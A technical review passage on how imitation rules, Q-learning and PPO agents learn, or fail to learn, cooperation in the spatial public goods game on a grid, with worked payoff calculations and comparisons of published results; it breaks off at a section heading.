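# Deep reinforcement learning and cooperation in spatial public goods games

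## The public goods game on a grid and the agents that learn to play it

The spatial public goods game is a model of cooperation in which agents on a grid decide each round whether to contribute to pools they share with their neighbours. Over a wide range of settings, each agent earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but all of them would earn more if everyone contributed than if no one did. The model is based on a laboratory experiment in economics in which a few people put money into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the total, and everyone takes an equal share, including those who put in nothing. States that share a fishery face a similar choice when they decide whether to limit their catch.

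Biologists and physicists have mostly studied the grid version with simulated agents that copy their more successful neighbours. In *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) treat this version as the null model of human cooperation, the basic case to which they add punishment, rewards or tolerance. Since 2025, Zhaoqilin Yang of Guizhou University and various co-authors, along with several other groups, have replaced the copying with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error from the payoffs they earn. It is an open question whether these networks learn to cooperate and keep cooperating in a game where each agent earns more by not doing so.

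### Rules and payoffs

The grid has L rows and L columns, with one agent in each cell. Its edges wrap around, so the agent at the right-hand end of a row neighbours the one at the left-hand end. *PPO-ACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets L to 200, which makes 40,000 agents. Each agent has four neighbours (above, below, left and right) and forms a group of five with them. It also belongs to the four groups centred on its neighbours, so it plays in five overlapping groups at once.

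An agent makes one choice per round, and the choice holds in all five groups. A cooperator pays one unit into each group's pool, five units in all. A defector pays nothing. Each pool then grows by the enhancement factor r, and the five members split it equally. In a group with N cooperators the payoffs are:

- for a cooperator, rN/5 − 1
- for a defector, rN/5

An agent's payoff for the round is the sum of its payoffs from its five groups. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) define the game this way in *GRPO-GCC*. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) used the same rules for imitating agents in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, and *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) keeps them for a newer learning method. A given value of r therefore creates the same incentives in all three papers, although their agents are very different.

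Perc and colleagues concede that a square grid does not look much like a real social network. They defend using it because it is the simplest structure that gives each agent a few fixed partners, and because no agent has a better position than any other.

### What a contribution costs and what it brings back

Suppose one agent switches from defecting to cooperating while all others keep their strategies. It contributes 5 units, one to each of its five pools. Each pool grows by r, and the agent gets back a fifth of that growth, so it recovers 5 × r/5 = r. Its own payoff therefore changes by r − 5, however many nearby agents cooperate.

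The other members of the five groups receive the remaining 4r. The population gains 5r − 5, which is also what each agent earns when everybody cooperates.

| r | Own return (r − 5) | Gain to other agents (4r) | Payoff to each agent if all cooperate (5r − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | −1 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | +1 | 24 | 25 |

Between r = 1 and r = 5, agents face a dilemma because contributing lowers an agent's own payoff but raises the population's total payoff. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) gives the same boundaries for a single group of n players. Below r = 1 cooperation creates no benefit for the group, and above r = n it is the selfish choice. In between, the only Nash equilibrium (a state in which nobody can gain by changing their own action alone) is for everyone to defect. Every group on the grid has n = 5, so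 the same result holds there. At exactly r = 5, an agent's action does not affect its own payoff for the round, so any pattern of cooperators and defectors is an equilibrium of the one-round game.

When r = 4, a value that recurs in the experiments, and everyone cooperates, each agent contributes 1 to each pool and gets 4 back. It therefore earns 3 in each of its five groups, or 15 in total. If everyone defects, everyone earns 0. A lone defector among cooperators has four contributors in each of its groups, so it receives 3.2 from each pool and earns 16. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1. In both settings, defecting earns one unit more than cooperating, a small gain compared with the 15-unit difference between full cooperation and full defection.

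The 20 units that a cooperator's payments produce at r = 4 do not spread evenly. How much another agent receives depends on how many groups it shares with the contributor. An adjacent agent shares two, and so does a diagonal one, although it is nobody's idea of a neighbour under the rules. An agent two steps away in a straight line shares one. The contributor itself thus gets back r, each of the eight surrounding agents gets 2r/5, and each of the four agents two steps away gets r/5. With r = 4 the map looks like this, with the contributor in the middle:

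```
 .     .    0.8    .     .
 .    1.6   1.6   1.6    .
0.8   1.6   4.0   1.6   0.8
 .    1.6   1.6   1.6    .
 .     .    0.8    .     .
```

Szolnoki and colleagues drew attention to these indirect links between agents that are not neighbours. In *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) give them as one reason a group game differs from a set of two-player games on the same grid. Because of them, a learning agent's payoff depends on the choices of twelve others, eight of whom are not its direct neighbours.

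### Doing better than others, and doing better than before

An agent can compare its payoff with its neighbours' payoffs or with what it would have earned from the other choice, and the two comparisons can favour opposite choices. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) distinguish them in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*. Within any one group, a defector out-earns a cooperator at every r, even where contributing is the selfish choice, because both receive the same share but only the cooperator contributes. At r = 6, a lone defector among cooperators earns 24 while its adjacent neighbours earn 22.6, so it looks like the one to copy, although it would earn 25 by cooperating.

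Adding up payoffs over five groups complicates the comparison again, because cooperators can earn more on average than defectors even though they earn less than the defectors in every mixed group. At r = 4, for example, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 15 and a defector surrounded by defectors earns 0. Agents that copy high earners respond to such differences, while agents that learn from their own results respond to something closer to the return on their own contribution.

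Because the payoff is linear, every extra contribution adds the same amount to the pool, and an agent's return on its own contribution does not depend on what its neighbours do. Hauert and McAvoy think linear public goods are probably the exception in nature, and they propose a multiplier that changes with the number of contributors. If it rises evenly from 3 with one contributor to 5 with all five, contributing to a single group is profitable under their formula when at least three of the other four members contribute, and unprofitable when fewer than two do. Agents in such a game face a tipping point, past which cooperation supports itself. The standard grid game has no such tipping point, so when trained agents cooperate at r = 4, the reason cannot be that the cooperation of others has made contributing profitable within the round.

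### Learning from reward

Imitating agents usually follow the Fermi rule, copying a neighbour with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff advantage. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such fixed copying rules with reinforcement learning, where an agent adjusts its behaviour based on the results of its own actions.

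In each round, a reinforcement learner receives a description of its situation, chooses an action and collects a reward. In *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the description consists of three numbers: the agent's current choice, the number of cooperators in the group centred on it, and the share of cooperators in the whole population. The agent then cooperates or defects, and in the plain version of the game its reward is its payoff. A policy is the rule that sets the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase its reward.

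The agent also counts rewards from future rounds, but at a discount. A reward k rounds away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now if γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the present round. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. *PPO-ACT* uses γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.96, which correspond to 100 and 25 rounds.

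When r is below 5, an agent with ordinary payoffs could recover the loss from cooperating only in later rounds. At r = 4, a contribution loses 1 unit now. An adjacent neighbour that cooperates in the next round is worth 1.6 units to the agent, or about 1.54 after discounting at 0.96. Counting just that next round, the agent recovers its loss if contributing raises each of its four neighbours' chances of cooperating by about 16 percentage points. The rules don't produce this response, so it would have to come from neighbours whose policies have learned to cooperate more when others have cooperated.

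A learner also needs to estimate a situation's value, which is the discounted reward it can expect from there on if it follows its policy. Many methods train a second network, the critic, to predict this value. Training then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.

Agents must also explore, since an agent that never cooperates gathers no evidence about what cooperating would earn. Exploration on the grid is noisy because all the agents explore at once. If all the other agents choose by coin toss at r = 4, their choices alone give an agent's payoff a standard deviation of 2.4, while its own cooperation changes its payoff by −1. A single agent needs many rounds to detect that effect. Forty thousand agents that pool their experience can detect it almost at once, and if they consider only the present round, they learn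 that defecting earns more.

The simplest learners store what they know in a table with a row for each situation. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps an estimated long-run value for each action in each row and mostly takes the action with the highest value. An agent that sees only its own choice and the number of cooperators among its four neighbours needs ten rows. If it also sees the share of cooperators among 40,000 agents, the table grows to about 400,000 rows, most of which the agent would rarely visit. A neural network instead passes these numbers through layers of adjustable weights to compute its output, so what it learns when 61% of the population cooperates carries over to 62%. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used way of training such a network in small, bounded steps.

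In *MAPPO-LCR*, all agents use the same network, which is called parameter sharing. Two agents in the same situation therefore have the same probability of cooperating, though their randomly sampled actions may differ, and every update changes the behaviour of the whole population.

### Discovering cooperation and sustaining it

Learning agents may never learn to cooperate, or they may learn to and later stop. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, formally define these as problems of discovery and maintenance. Discovery is whether training from an untrained policy ever reaches a cooperative one. Maintenance is how long cooperation lasts when training continues from a policy that has already passed a test of cooperation.

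Learning agents can fail to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game related to the public goods game. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained agents against each other in games that had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The agents could have learned "grim trigger", which here means cooperating only after a round in which both players cooperated. If both agents follow this policy, neither has a reason to stop. But they did not learn it, or any other policy that maintains cooperation, even under extremely favourable payoffs. People do find such strategies in laboratory games with similar settings.

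Hao and colleagues produced the second failure in two small two-agent games, one about production and exchange and one about keeping a shared resource clean. They started every run from the same cooperative policy and multiplied all rewards by a constant, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Larger constants made cooperation more fragile when the critic's learning signal could alter the layers it shared with the policy, but cooperation almost always survived when they blocked that signal. The result depended on the training settings, and under some of them cooperation collapsed even without a critic. The learning process can therefore destroy cooperation even when the incentives stay the same. Neither game is played on a grid, but the network in *PPO-ACT* has the same kind of shared layers.

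Grid experiments usually begin with defectors in the upper half and cooperators in the lower, with each cell assigned either action at random with equal probability, or with defectors everywhere. The all-defector start is the hardest test of discovering cooperation for agents that learn by imitation, because they have only defectors to copy. In *PPO-ACT*, Yang and colleagues present this as a weakness of the Fermi rule that their method overcomes. For a neural network, however, the starting pattern is only the first input. An untrained network typically gives both actions a substantial probability, so cooperators appear in the next round. A stricter test of discovery would start from a network that had already learned to defect. If the network has already practised cooperation elsewhere, an all-defector grid is closer to a test of sustaining cooperation.

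## What imitation and Q-learning achieve on the grid

Before turning to deep networks, researchers ran the spatial public goods game with simpler agents that either copy their neighbours or use Q-learning. Both kinds can sustain some cooperation below r = 5, where an agent's own contribution returns less to it than it put in. They are also the baselines in the deep learning papers, so the progress reported there depends partly on how well the simpler agents play.

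### The Fermi rule

An imitating agent never works out what its own action earned it. In the simulations of Szolnoki and colleagues, the program picks an agent and one of its four neighbours at random and adds up what each of them earned in its five groups. Under the Fermi rule, the agent then copies the neighbour's action with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K])

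where K is the noise in the decision. If the two payoffs are equal, W is one half. With K = 0.5, a common setting for groups of five, the agent copies a neighbour that earns one unit more with probability 0.88, and a neighbour that earns one unit less with probability 0.12. As K approaches zero, agents copy only higher earners. If K is very large, they more or less toss a coin.

### How clusters keep cooperators alive

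Cooperators can survive at r = 4 even though this rule doesn't take future payoffs into account. Each contribution benefits the contributor and twelve nearby agents, so if most of those agents also cooperate, the cooperators can earn higher payoffs than the defectors beside them. The payoffs in this table follow from the rules of the game at r = 4, and the last column applies the Fermi rule with K = 0.5.

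| Arrangement | Cooperator's payoff | Adjacent defector's payoff | Chance that the defector copies the cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator among defectors | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Block of 2 × 2 cooperators | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Block of 3 × 3, at a corner | 5.4 | 4.0 | 0.94 |
| Block of 3 × 3, middle of a side | 7.8 | 5.6 | 0.99 |
| Straight front between two large areas | 9.4 | 5.6 | above 0.99 |
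| Lone defector among cooperators | 13.4 | 16.0 | 0.01 |

A lone cooperator soon switches to defecting, because all its neighbours earn more. A block of four roughly breaks even. A block of nine earns more than the defectors along its edges, so they copy it and the block grows. From a random start, cooperation therefore tends to fall as scattered cooperators disappear, then recover as the remaining clusters expand. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2011) describes this dip and recovery as typical. Cooperators survive this way because clustering lets them benefit mostly one another, which is called network reciprocity.

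The last row of the table shows why cooperators do not take over. A single defector inside a cooperative area earns 16 while its neighbours earn 13.4, so they copy it. But once all four neighbours have switched, each of them earns 10.4 while the cooperators directly beyond them earn 12.6, so they start copying those cooperators. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026), a mathematical treatment of imitation in this game, reports a similar result for random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Isolated clusters of defectors grow and shrink repeatedly when there is noise, and single defectors sometimes vanish.

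Cooperators should advance at any r above about 2.3 if the front between them and defectors stays straight. In simulations they need a much higher r, because noise makes the front ragged and a defector that sticks out into cooperative territory collects from many contributors. Szolnoki and Perc started some runs at r = 3.7 with cooperators and defectors in separate areas, and the defectors advanced until no cooperators remained.

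### What the thresholds depend on

Perc and colleagues give the usual reference values for the grid at an intermediate level of noise. Some cooperators survive if r is above 3.74, and defectors disappear if r is above 5.49. Contributing becomes the selfish choice at r = 5, so between 3.74 and 5 imitation can preserve cooperation that self-interest would end. Between 5 and 5.49, some imitators keep defecting although they would earn more by contributing. They compare themselves with their neighbours, and a lone defector among cooperators earns more than its neighbours up to r = 8.3.

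Noise (K) affects group games and two-player games differently. When Szolnoki and colleagues had agents on the same grid play in pairs, cooperators did best at an intermediate K, and the grid gave them no advantage when K was very small or very large. In groups of five, the r that cooperators need to survive falls steadily as K shrinks, so they do best when agents copy high earners most reliably. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference to shared groups, which link agents that are not neighbours.

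Larger groups also help, at least when r is measured as a share of group size. In a population where everybody mixes with everybody, cooperators need r to exceed the number of players in a group. Szolnoki and Perc enlarged the groups on a grid from 5 to as many as 445 agents and found that cooperators survived when r was a smaller and smaller fraction of the group size, particularly when agents still copied only their nearest neighbours. This contradicted the traditional assumption that very large groups on a grid would give much the same result as a fully mixed population. However, when few defectors were left in large groups, each could draw on many contributors, and in some runs the defectors recovered and eliminated cooperation.

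Simulations give a threshold for one network and one noise level at a time. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) derives a critical enhancement factor for any network under weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly influence copying. In the Fermi rule, this corresponds to a very large K. The derivation begins with one cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no influence, the cooperator's strategy would eventually take over the population with probability 1/N. Cooperation counts as favoured if payoffs raise this probability above 1/N.

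To find out when it is, Wang and Su trace strategies backwards. Every agent got its strategy from some neighbour, which got it from another, and the trails of any two agents eventually meet. The sooner they meet, the more likely the two agents are to have the same strategy. Combined with the payoffs from each group, these meeting times give the r at which cooperators start to do better than their rivals. On the grid, with agents that compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, the result is

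r* = 5(N − 1) / (N − 5)

which for 40,000 agents is 5.0005. If payoffs hardly matter, in other words, the grid gives cooperators practically no help. The lower threshold of 3.74 depends on agents that copy higher earners fairly reliably. (The two numbers also answer slightly different questions, since one concerns a takeover from a single cooperator and the other the survival of a mixed population.)

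Small changes to the copying rule move the critical factor a long way. Under what theorists call death-birth updating, a random agent gives up its place and its neighbours compete to fill it, with an edge for those that earn more. Wang and Su's formula then gives 25/7, or about 3.57, for a large grid. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, studied a rule in which an agent weighs its own strategy against those of all four neighbours, with an extra parameter τ for its reluctance to change. On a large grid their condition reduces to

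r* = 25 / (5 + 4 / (2 + e^τ))

The threshold is 3.95 without added reluctance (τ = 0). It rises towards 5 as reluctance grows, and falls to the death-birth value of 3.57 at the opposite extreme. All of these agents imitate on the same grid and for the same payoffs, so a threshold for "imitation" means little unless the exact rule is stated.

Networks other than the grid vary widely in how much they favour cooperation. Wang and Su computed the critical factor for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight agents, and it was attainable in all of them except those in which every agent is linked to every other. In those networks all agents belong to the same groups, so a defector always earns more than a cooperator, and imitators drift towards defection even at values of r where each would gain by contributing. Real networks were less favourable than regular ones. In an alliance network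 of 16 tribes in New Guinea, r had to be about twice the average number of allies for imitation to favour cooperation.

### Why imitators cannot leave an all-defecting grid

Imitation can only spread actions that some agent is already using, so a grid of all defectors or all cooperators never changes, whatever r is. A grid of cooperators would stay cooperative even at r = 2, so a final cooperation rate of 100% does not prove that cooperation could withstand a single defector.

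Researchers can get around this by adding mutations, occasional random changes of action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, gave their imitating agents a mutation probability of 1%. One mutant is rarely enough. At r = 4, a lone cooperator earns 2.6 less than each of its neighbours and will probably go back to defecting at its next comparison. Several mutants have to appear side by side within a short time to form a block that can survive.

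### One step of Q-learning

A Q-learner can cooperate even when none of its neighbours do, because it chooses its own actions and picks some at random. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each of 10,000 agents has its own table with three rows. The first row applies if most of the agent's four neighbours cooperated in the last round, the second if two did, and the third if most defected. Each row holds one value for cooperating and one for defecting. In 99% of rounds the agent takes the action with the higher value, and otherwise it chooses at random.

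After each round the agent updates the value of the action it took:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the new situation)

The learning rate α is 0.1 and sets how fast new results replace old ones. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward is the agent's payoff from the group centred on itself and excludes its payoffs from the other four groups.

Take an agent at r = 4 whose neighbours mostly defected in the last round. Its values are 2.0 for cooperating and 2.1 for defecting, so it would normally defect, but this time it explores and cooperates. Two of its neighbours cooperate as well. The pool then holds three contributions and the agent earns 4 × 3/5 − 1 = 1.4. It is now in the situation with two cooperating neighbours, where its best value is, say, 3.0. The update gives

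0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (1.4 + 0.9 × 3.0) = 2.21

Cooperating now has the higher value, and the agent will choose it the next time most of its neighbours defect.

If the agent had defected in that round, it would have earned 1.6, and the value of defecting would have risen to 2.32. The future term in the update is the same in both cases, because the neighbours choose at the same moment as the agent and the agent's own action is not part of its next situation. The update therefore gives no direct credit for any response that the action may bring about later. Only the immediate payoffs differ, at 1.4 for cooperating and 1.6 for defecting, and at r = 4 defecting earns 0.2 more whatever the neighbours do.

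### Why Q-learners cooperate below r = 5

Zheng and colleagues still found some cooperation among their Q-learners above a threshold of about r = 3.29, compared with 4.59 for agents that used the Fermi rule. Just above the imitators' threshold, at r = 4.60, about 13% of them cooperated, in clusters that kept shifting, whereas the cooperating Q-learners at r = 3.32 were scattered evenly over the grid. Cooperation among the Q-learners stayed near one half for a while, then declined and levelled off, without the dip and recovery seen when clusters first have to form.

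Zheng and colleagues attribute this to foresight. If all four neighbours defect, an agent at r = 3.32 earns nothing by defecting and loses 0.34 by cooperating. With one cooperating neighbour, it earns 0.33 by cooperating and 0.66 by defecting, but if the agents keep taking the higher payoff, soon they all defect and earn nothing. Zheng and colleagues think that agents with a long horizon learn to avoid this, and cite as evidence that cooperation vanished when γ was small or α was large.

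The update rule makes that explanation unlikely, because an agent's action is not part of its own next situation. Outdated values could produce the same pattern without any agent anticipating how others will respond. While defection is common it earns little reward, so its value falls, eventually below the value of cooperating, which the agent has hardly updated. The agent then tries cooperating for a while. Zheng and colleagues saw roughly this when they followed one agent's values in mostly defecting neighbourhoods. Defecting usually had the higher value, but cooperating overtook it from time to time, and more often when they raised r to 3.4. A long horizon would also help. With γ = 0.9, the stored values and their swings can be up to ten times as large as a single round's reward, while the immediate advantage of defecting stays at 0.34. The effect would be stronger if neighbours happened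 to cooperate in the same rounds.

The Fermi-rule threshold of 4.59 is well above the 3.74 in Perc and colleagues' review, probably because Zheng and colleagues count only the payoff from an agent's own group. Szolnoki and Perc tested that change separately for imitators, and it raised the threshold in groups of five to about 0.915 × 5, or 4.58. Q-learners do better than imitators in this reduced game, but it is unclear whether they would under the standard payoffs, where imitators already survive from about 3.7.

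In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues let agents stay out of the game for a fixed income of 1. The threshold for some cooperation fell to about r = 2.02. When most agents stay out, defectors have nobody to exploit, and a few cooperators can do better than those who abstain. But between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, a higher r led to less cooperation. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to agents that wavered between defecting and abstaining, which made the environment harder for their neighbours to predict.

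### What the agents can observe

In Li and colleagues' model, each row of an agent's Q-table combines its own last action with the number of the other four group members who contributed, which gives ten rows. This lets an agent learn, in principle, that its contributions tend to lead others to contribute later. Unlike in the standard game, agents choose separately whether to contribute in each of their five groups, but they learn only from the group centred on themselves.

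Cooperation among the Q-learners first appeared at r = 2.67 and jumped again at about r = 4.0, while imitators in the same study needed about 4.8. At r = 5, where a contribution returns exactly its own value to the contributor, the Q-learners cooperated about 97% of the time. Between the two jumps, agents that mostly contributed alternated with agents that mostly did not, forming a chessboard pattern that was clear in the middle of this range and blurred near either jump. This is nearly the reverse of network reciprocity, since the contributors are surrounded by free-riders instead of by one another. Li and colleagues found that the pattern helps cooperation start at the first jump but holds it back at the second.

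They also let each simulation run for ten billion steps before they began to measure. Long-sighted agents that rarely explored were the most likely to return one another's contributions.

*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) varied how many neighbours each agent could observe in a prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation was highest at about three or four. Observing more neighbours gives an agent more complete information, but also more situations to learn about, each of which it meets less often. Zheng and colleagues, in their 2026 review, treat the choice of what agents observe as a central part of any such model, and they criticise the many public goods studies in which agents see only their own past action. Across the studies they survey, cooperation tends to be strongest when agents forget slowly and look far ahead.

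Some studies combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as Shen and colleagues did in 2024 with the Fermi rule and Q-learning. Li and colleagues mention an earlier hybrid that also produced a chessboard pattern, though it was only semi-stable.

### The baselines in the deep learning papers

The papers on PPO and related methods include runs of both simple learners on the standard grid, with payoffs from all five groups. In *PPO-ACT*, Yang and colleagues found some cooperation under the Fermi rule from r = 3.7 and full cooperation from r = 5.1. The first threshold agrees with the 3.74 in the review by Perc and colleagues, but the second is clearly below their 5.49. The gap could come from a different noise level or from the size of the grid, since the last few defectors are more likely to die out by chance on a small grid.

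In the same paper, Q-learning produces about 42% cooperation at r = 4.0. Cooperation rises slowly with r but stays below 60% even at r = 6. Similar figures appear at other values of r in other papers, including *TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested a harsher setting.

| r | Cooperation under the Fermi rule | Cooperation under Q-learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | none after 300 rounds | below 40% | *TUC-PPO* |
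| 4.0 | about 57% | about 42% | *PPO-ACT* |
| 4.0 | below 60% | about 41% | *GRPO-GCC* |
| 4.3 | about 68% | moderate | *LMFPPO-UBP* |
| 4.4 | about 76% | just under 50% | *MAPPO-LCR* |

Yang is the first author of four of these five papers, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation. Still, the Fermi results look consistent with network reciprocity. In *MAPPO-LCR* the surviving defectors form thin filaments between areas of cooperators. In *LMFPPO-UBP* cooperation rises to nearly 80% in the first 400 rounds and then falls to 68%, which would fit a smooth front that advances and then breaks up.

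The Q-learning results are harder to accept. At r = 6 there is no dilemma, because an agent gains one unit by contributing, whatever the others do. A learner rewarded only for its own payoff should nearly always contribute, yet these agents do so less than 60% of the time. In *PPO-ACT*, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the Q-table, which they say cannot represent how agents at different places on the grid affect one another. But at r = 6 an agent does not need to know anything about the grid, because cooperating is the best action in every row of the table.

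Built-in exploration could explain much of the plateau. Suppose agents choose at random in a share ε of rounds, cooperating or defecting with equal probability. The cooperation rate would then range from ε/2, if every agent prefers to defect, to 1 − ε/2, if every agent prefers to cooperate. An exploration rate of 84% would give a floor of 42% and a ceiling of 58%, very close to the figures at r = 4 and r = 6. With the 1% that Zheng and colleagues used, the ceiling would be 99.5%.

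Exploration alone would produce a sudden step at r = 5, but the reported rise is gradual. Noisy Q-values would smooth out the step. If the learning rate is high, the last few payoffs determine which action looks better, and those depend far more on what the neighbours happened to do than on the agent's own choice. The agents may also not have finished learning. The baselines in *PPO-ACT* run for 10,000 rounds, in which an agent that explores 1% of the time tries its less favoured action only about 50 times, spread over all the rows of its table. Many agents may therefore still be acting on their random initial preferences, which would also leave cooperation near one half.

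Final percentages cannot distinguish between these explanations. A run at r = 6 with little exploration and many more rounds could, because any sound Q-learner should end up close to full cooperation there. Until someone reports such a run, the plateau is weak evidence about what tabular Q-learning can achieve, especially since Li and colleagues reached 97% with a table at r = 5, although in a game with separate choices for each group. The Fermi rule is the more dependable baseline. At r = 4 it leaves a little over half of the population cooperating, without any learning about consequences.

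### Networks in place of tables

A deep Q-network estimates the values with a neural network instead of storing them in a table. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and the same target as before, the reward plus the discounted best value in the new situation. The agent can then handle far more than ten situations, so its input can include, for example, everything its neighbours did in the last forty rounds.

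*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) applies this method to a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. Each agent has two networks. It uses one to make a single choice to cooperate or defect with all its partners, and the other to choose which of its four neighbours to play with. Two neighbours play only if both choose to. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns between 1 and 2 from a cooperator, depending on the setting, and all other payoffs are zero.

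The agents remember earlier rounds, with a weight that shrinks by a constant factor for each round further back. A factor of 0.5 gives a memory of 7 rounds, and a factor of 0.9 gives 44 rounds. Agents learned to recognise defecting neighbours and to prefer cooperative ones, and cooperators began to cluster together. The agents cooperated more and earned higher average payoffs than an imitation baseline, and a longer memory made learning more efficient.

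It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the deep networks. Each agent's reward is its payoff minus what agents with the opposite action earn on average across the population, with more weight on that average if many neighbours chose that action, so the training includes a form of social comparison. The option to refuse a partner probably matters even more. A defector that nobody will play with earns nothing, which makes it worthwhile to cooperate in order to keep partners. Agents in the standard public goods game have no such option. They belong to the same five groups in every round and can respond to a defector only by no longer contributing, which hurts the cooperators in those groups just as much.

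## What plain policy-gradient agents learn

Unlike Q-learning, policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjust action probabilities directly. When Yang et al. train PPO agents from scratch on the game's own payoffs, nearly all of them end up defecting if r is below 5 and cooperating if r is above 5. At r = 4, where imitation keeps just over half of the population cooperating, all PPO agents end up defecting.

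### From three numbers to an action

In *TUC-PPO*, Yang and colleagues give the network the same three inputs as in *MAPPO-LCR*, except that the count of nearby cooperators leaves out the agent itself. Two layers of 64 units process these numbers, and two output branches use the result. One branch, the actor, gives each action a score and converts the scores into a probability of cooperating:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[score for defecting − score for cooperating])

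The score for cooperating minus the score for defecting is the log-odds of cooperating. Log-odds of 0, 2, and −2 correspond to p = 0.5, 0.88, and 0.12. The other branch, the critic, outputs V, its estimate of the situation's value.

All 40,000 agents use the same network, which has 4,611 weights. The overall share of cooperators is the same for every agent in a given round, so agents can differ only in their own last action and their number of cooperating neighbours. That makes ten possible situations, and the network assigns a probability of cooperating to each. If the probability is 0.3 for defectors with two cooperating neighbours, about 30% of them, determined at random, will cooperate next.

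### How PPO changes the probabilities

After a round, PPO compares what happened with what the critic predicted:

ψ = reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Suppose γ = 0.96, the critic predicted 250 for the current situation and 252 for the next, and the agent earned 9. Then ψ = 9 + 241.92 − 250 = 0.92. The round went better than predicted, so PPO makes the agent's action more likely in the same situation. The next situation includes the action the agent has just taken, so the critic could in principle credit an action with its later effects. The Q-learners of Zheng and colleagues did not receive their own last action as input.

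PPO can also add up the errors of several rounds. The result is the advantage estimate:

A = ψ₀ + γλ × ψ₁ + (γλ)² × ψ₂ + …

Here ψ₀ is the error in the current round, ψ₁ is the error in the next, and so on. The weight λ sets how much PPO relies on actual later rewards rather than the critic's prediction. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.96, each round's error has 0.912 times the weight of the previous round's.

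To limit the size of an update, PPO looks at the ratio q between the new and the old probability of the action the agent took, and maximises the average of

min[q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

The clip function replaces any q outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. In these papers, ε = 0.2. If an agent cooperated with probability 0.5 and the advantage was positive, raising the probability increases PPO's objective only up to 0.6. If the advantage was negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.4. This limit applies to each update separately, so the probability can still change a lot over many updates. For example, ten updates that each cut it by a fifth would take it from 0.5 to about 0.05.

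Changing λ or ε made no difference in Yang and colleagues' tests for *PPO-ACT*. They don't explain why, but their printed algorithm suggests a reason. The program updates the network after every round, so the advantage estimate has only one term and doesn't depend on λ. If the program also takes only one gradient step per round, q is exactly 1 at that step, so the clip never applies and ε has no effect.

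The critic learns by reducing its squared prediction error, the average of (V − R)², where R is the discounted reward that agents actually collected. The last part of the objective is the entropy bonus. It rewards the policy for its randomness, measured by

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.06 at p = 0.99. PPO adjusts the weights to increase

clipped objective − δ × critic loss + ρ × H

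with δ = 0.5 and, by default, ρ = 0.001 or 0.01. Because actor and critic share their first two layers, reducing the critic's error also changes the policy, which is the route by which Hao and colleagues saw cooperation collapse in their two-agent games.

### The switch at r = 5

Four of the papers include plain PPO as a comparison, with 50 independent runs for each value of r. In all four, cooperation is at or near 0% up to r = 4.9 and reaches 100% from r = 5.1. The rate is sometimes slightly above zero under full defection because some agents still choose at random. Results are mixed only at r = 5. In the table, the averages are midpoints of the published 95% intervals and the spreads are calculated from their widths, except for MAPPO, where the paper gives both figures.

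| Method | Source | Average cooperation at r = 5 | 95% interval | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | *TUC-PPO* | 52% | 38–66% | about 50 points |
| PPO | *MAPPO-LCR* | about 43% | 35–50% | about 27 points |
| PPO | *LMFPPO-UBP* | about 39% | 30–47% | about 31 points |
| LMFPPO | *LMFPPO-UBP* | 50% | 40–60% | about 36 points |
| MAPPO | *MAPPO-LCR* | 42.5% | 40–45% | 9.7 points |

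In *TUC-PPO*, every run of PPO ended with either no cooperation or full cooperation, and the interval corresponds to 26 cooperative runs out of 50. MAPPO and LMFPPO, variants of PPO that give the critic or the whole network different inputs, do not change the threshold.

Defection takes over quickly. With PPO, this takes fewer than 10 rounds at r = 4 in *PPO-ACT*, which uses a high learning rate of 0.01. With MAPPO and a learning rate of 0.001, it takes roughly 100 rounds at r = 4.4.

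### The sign of the own return

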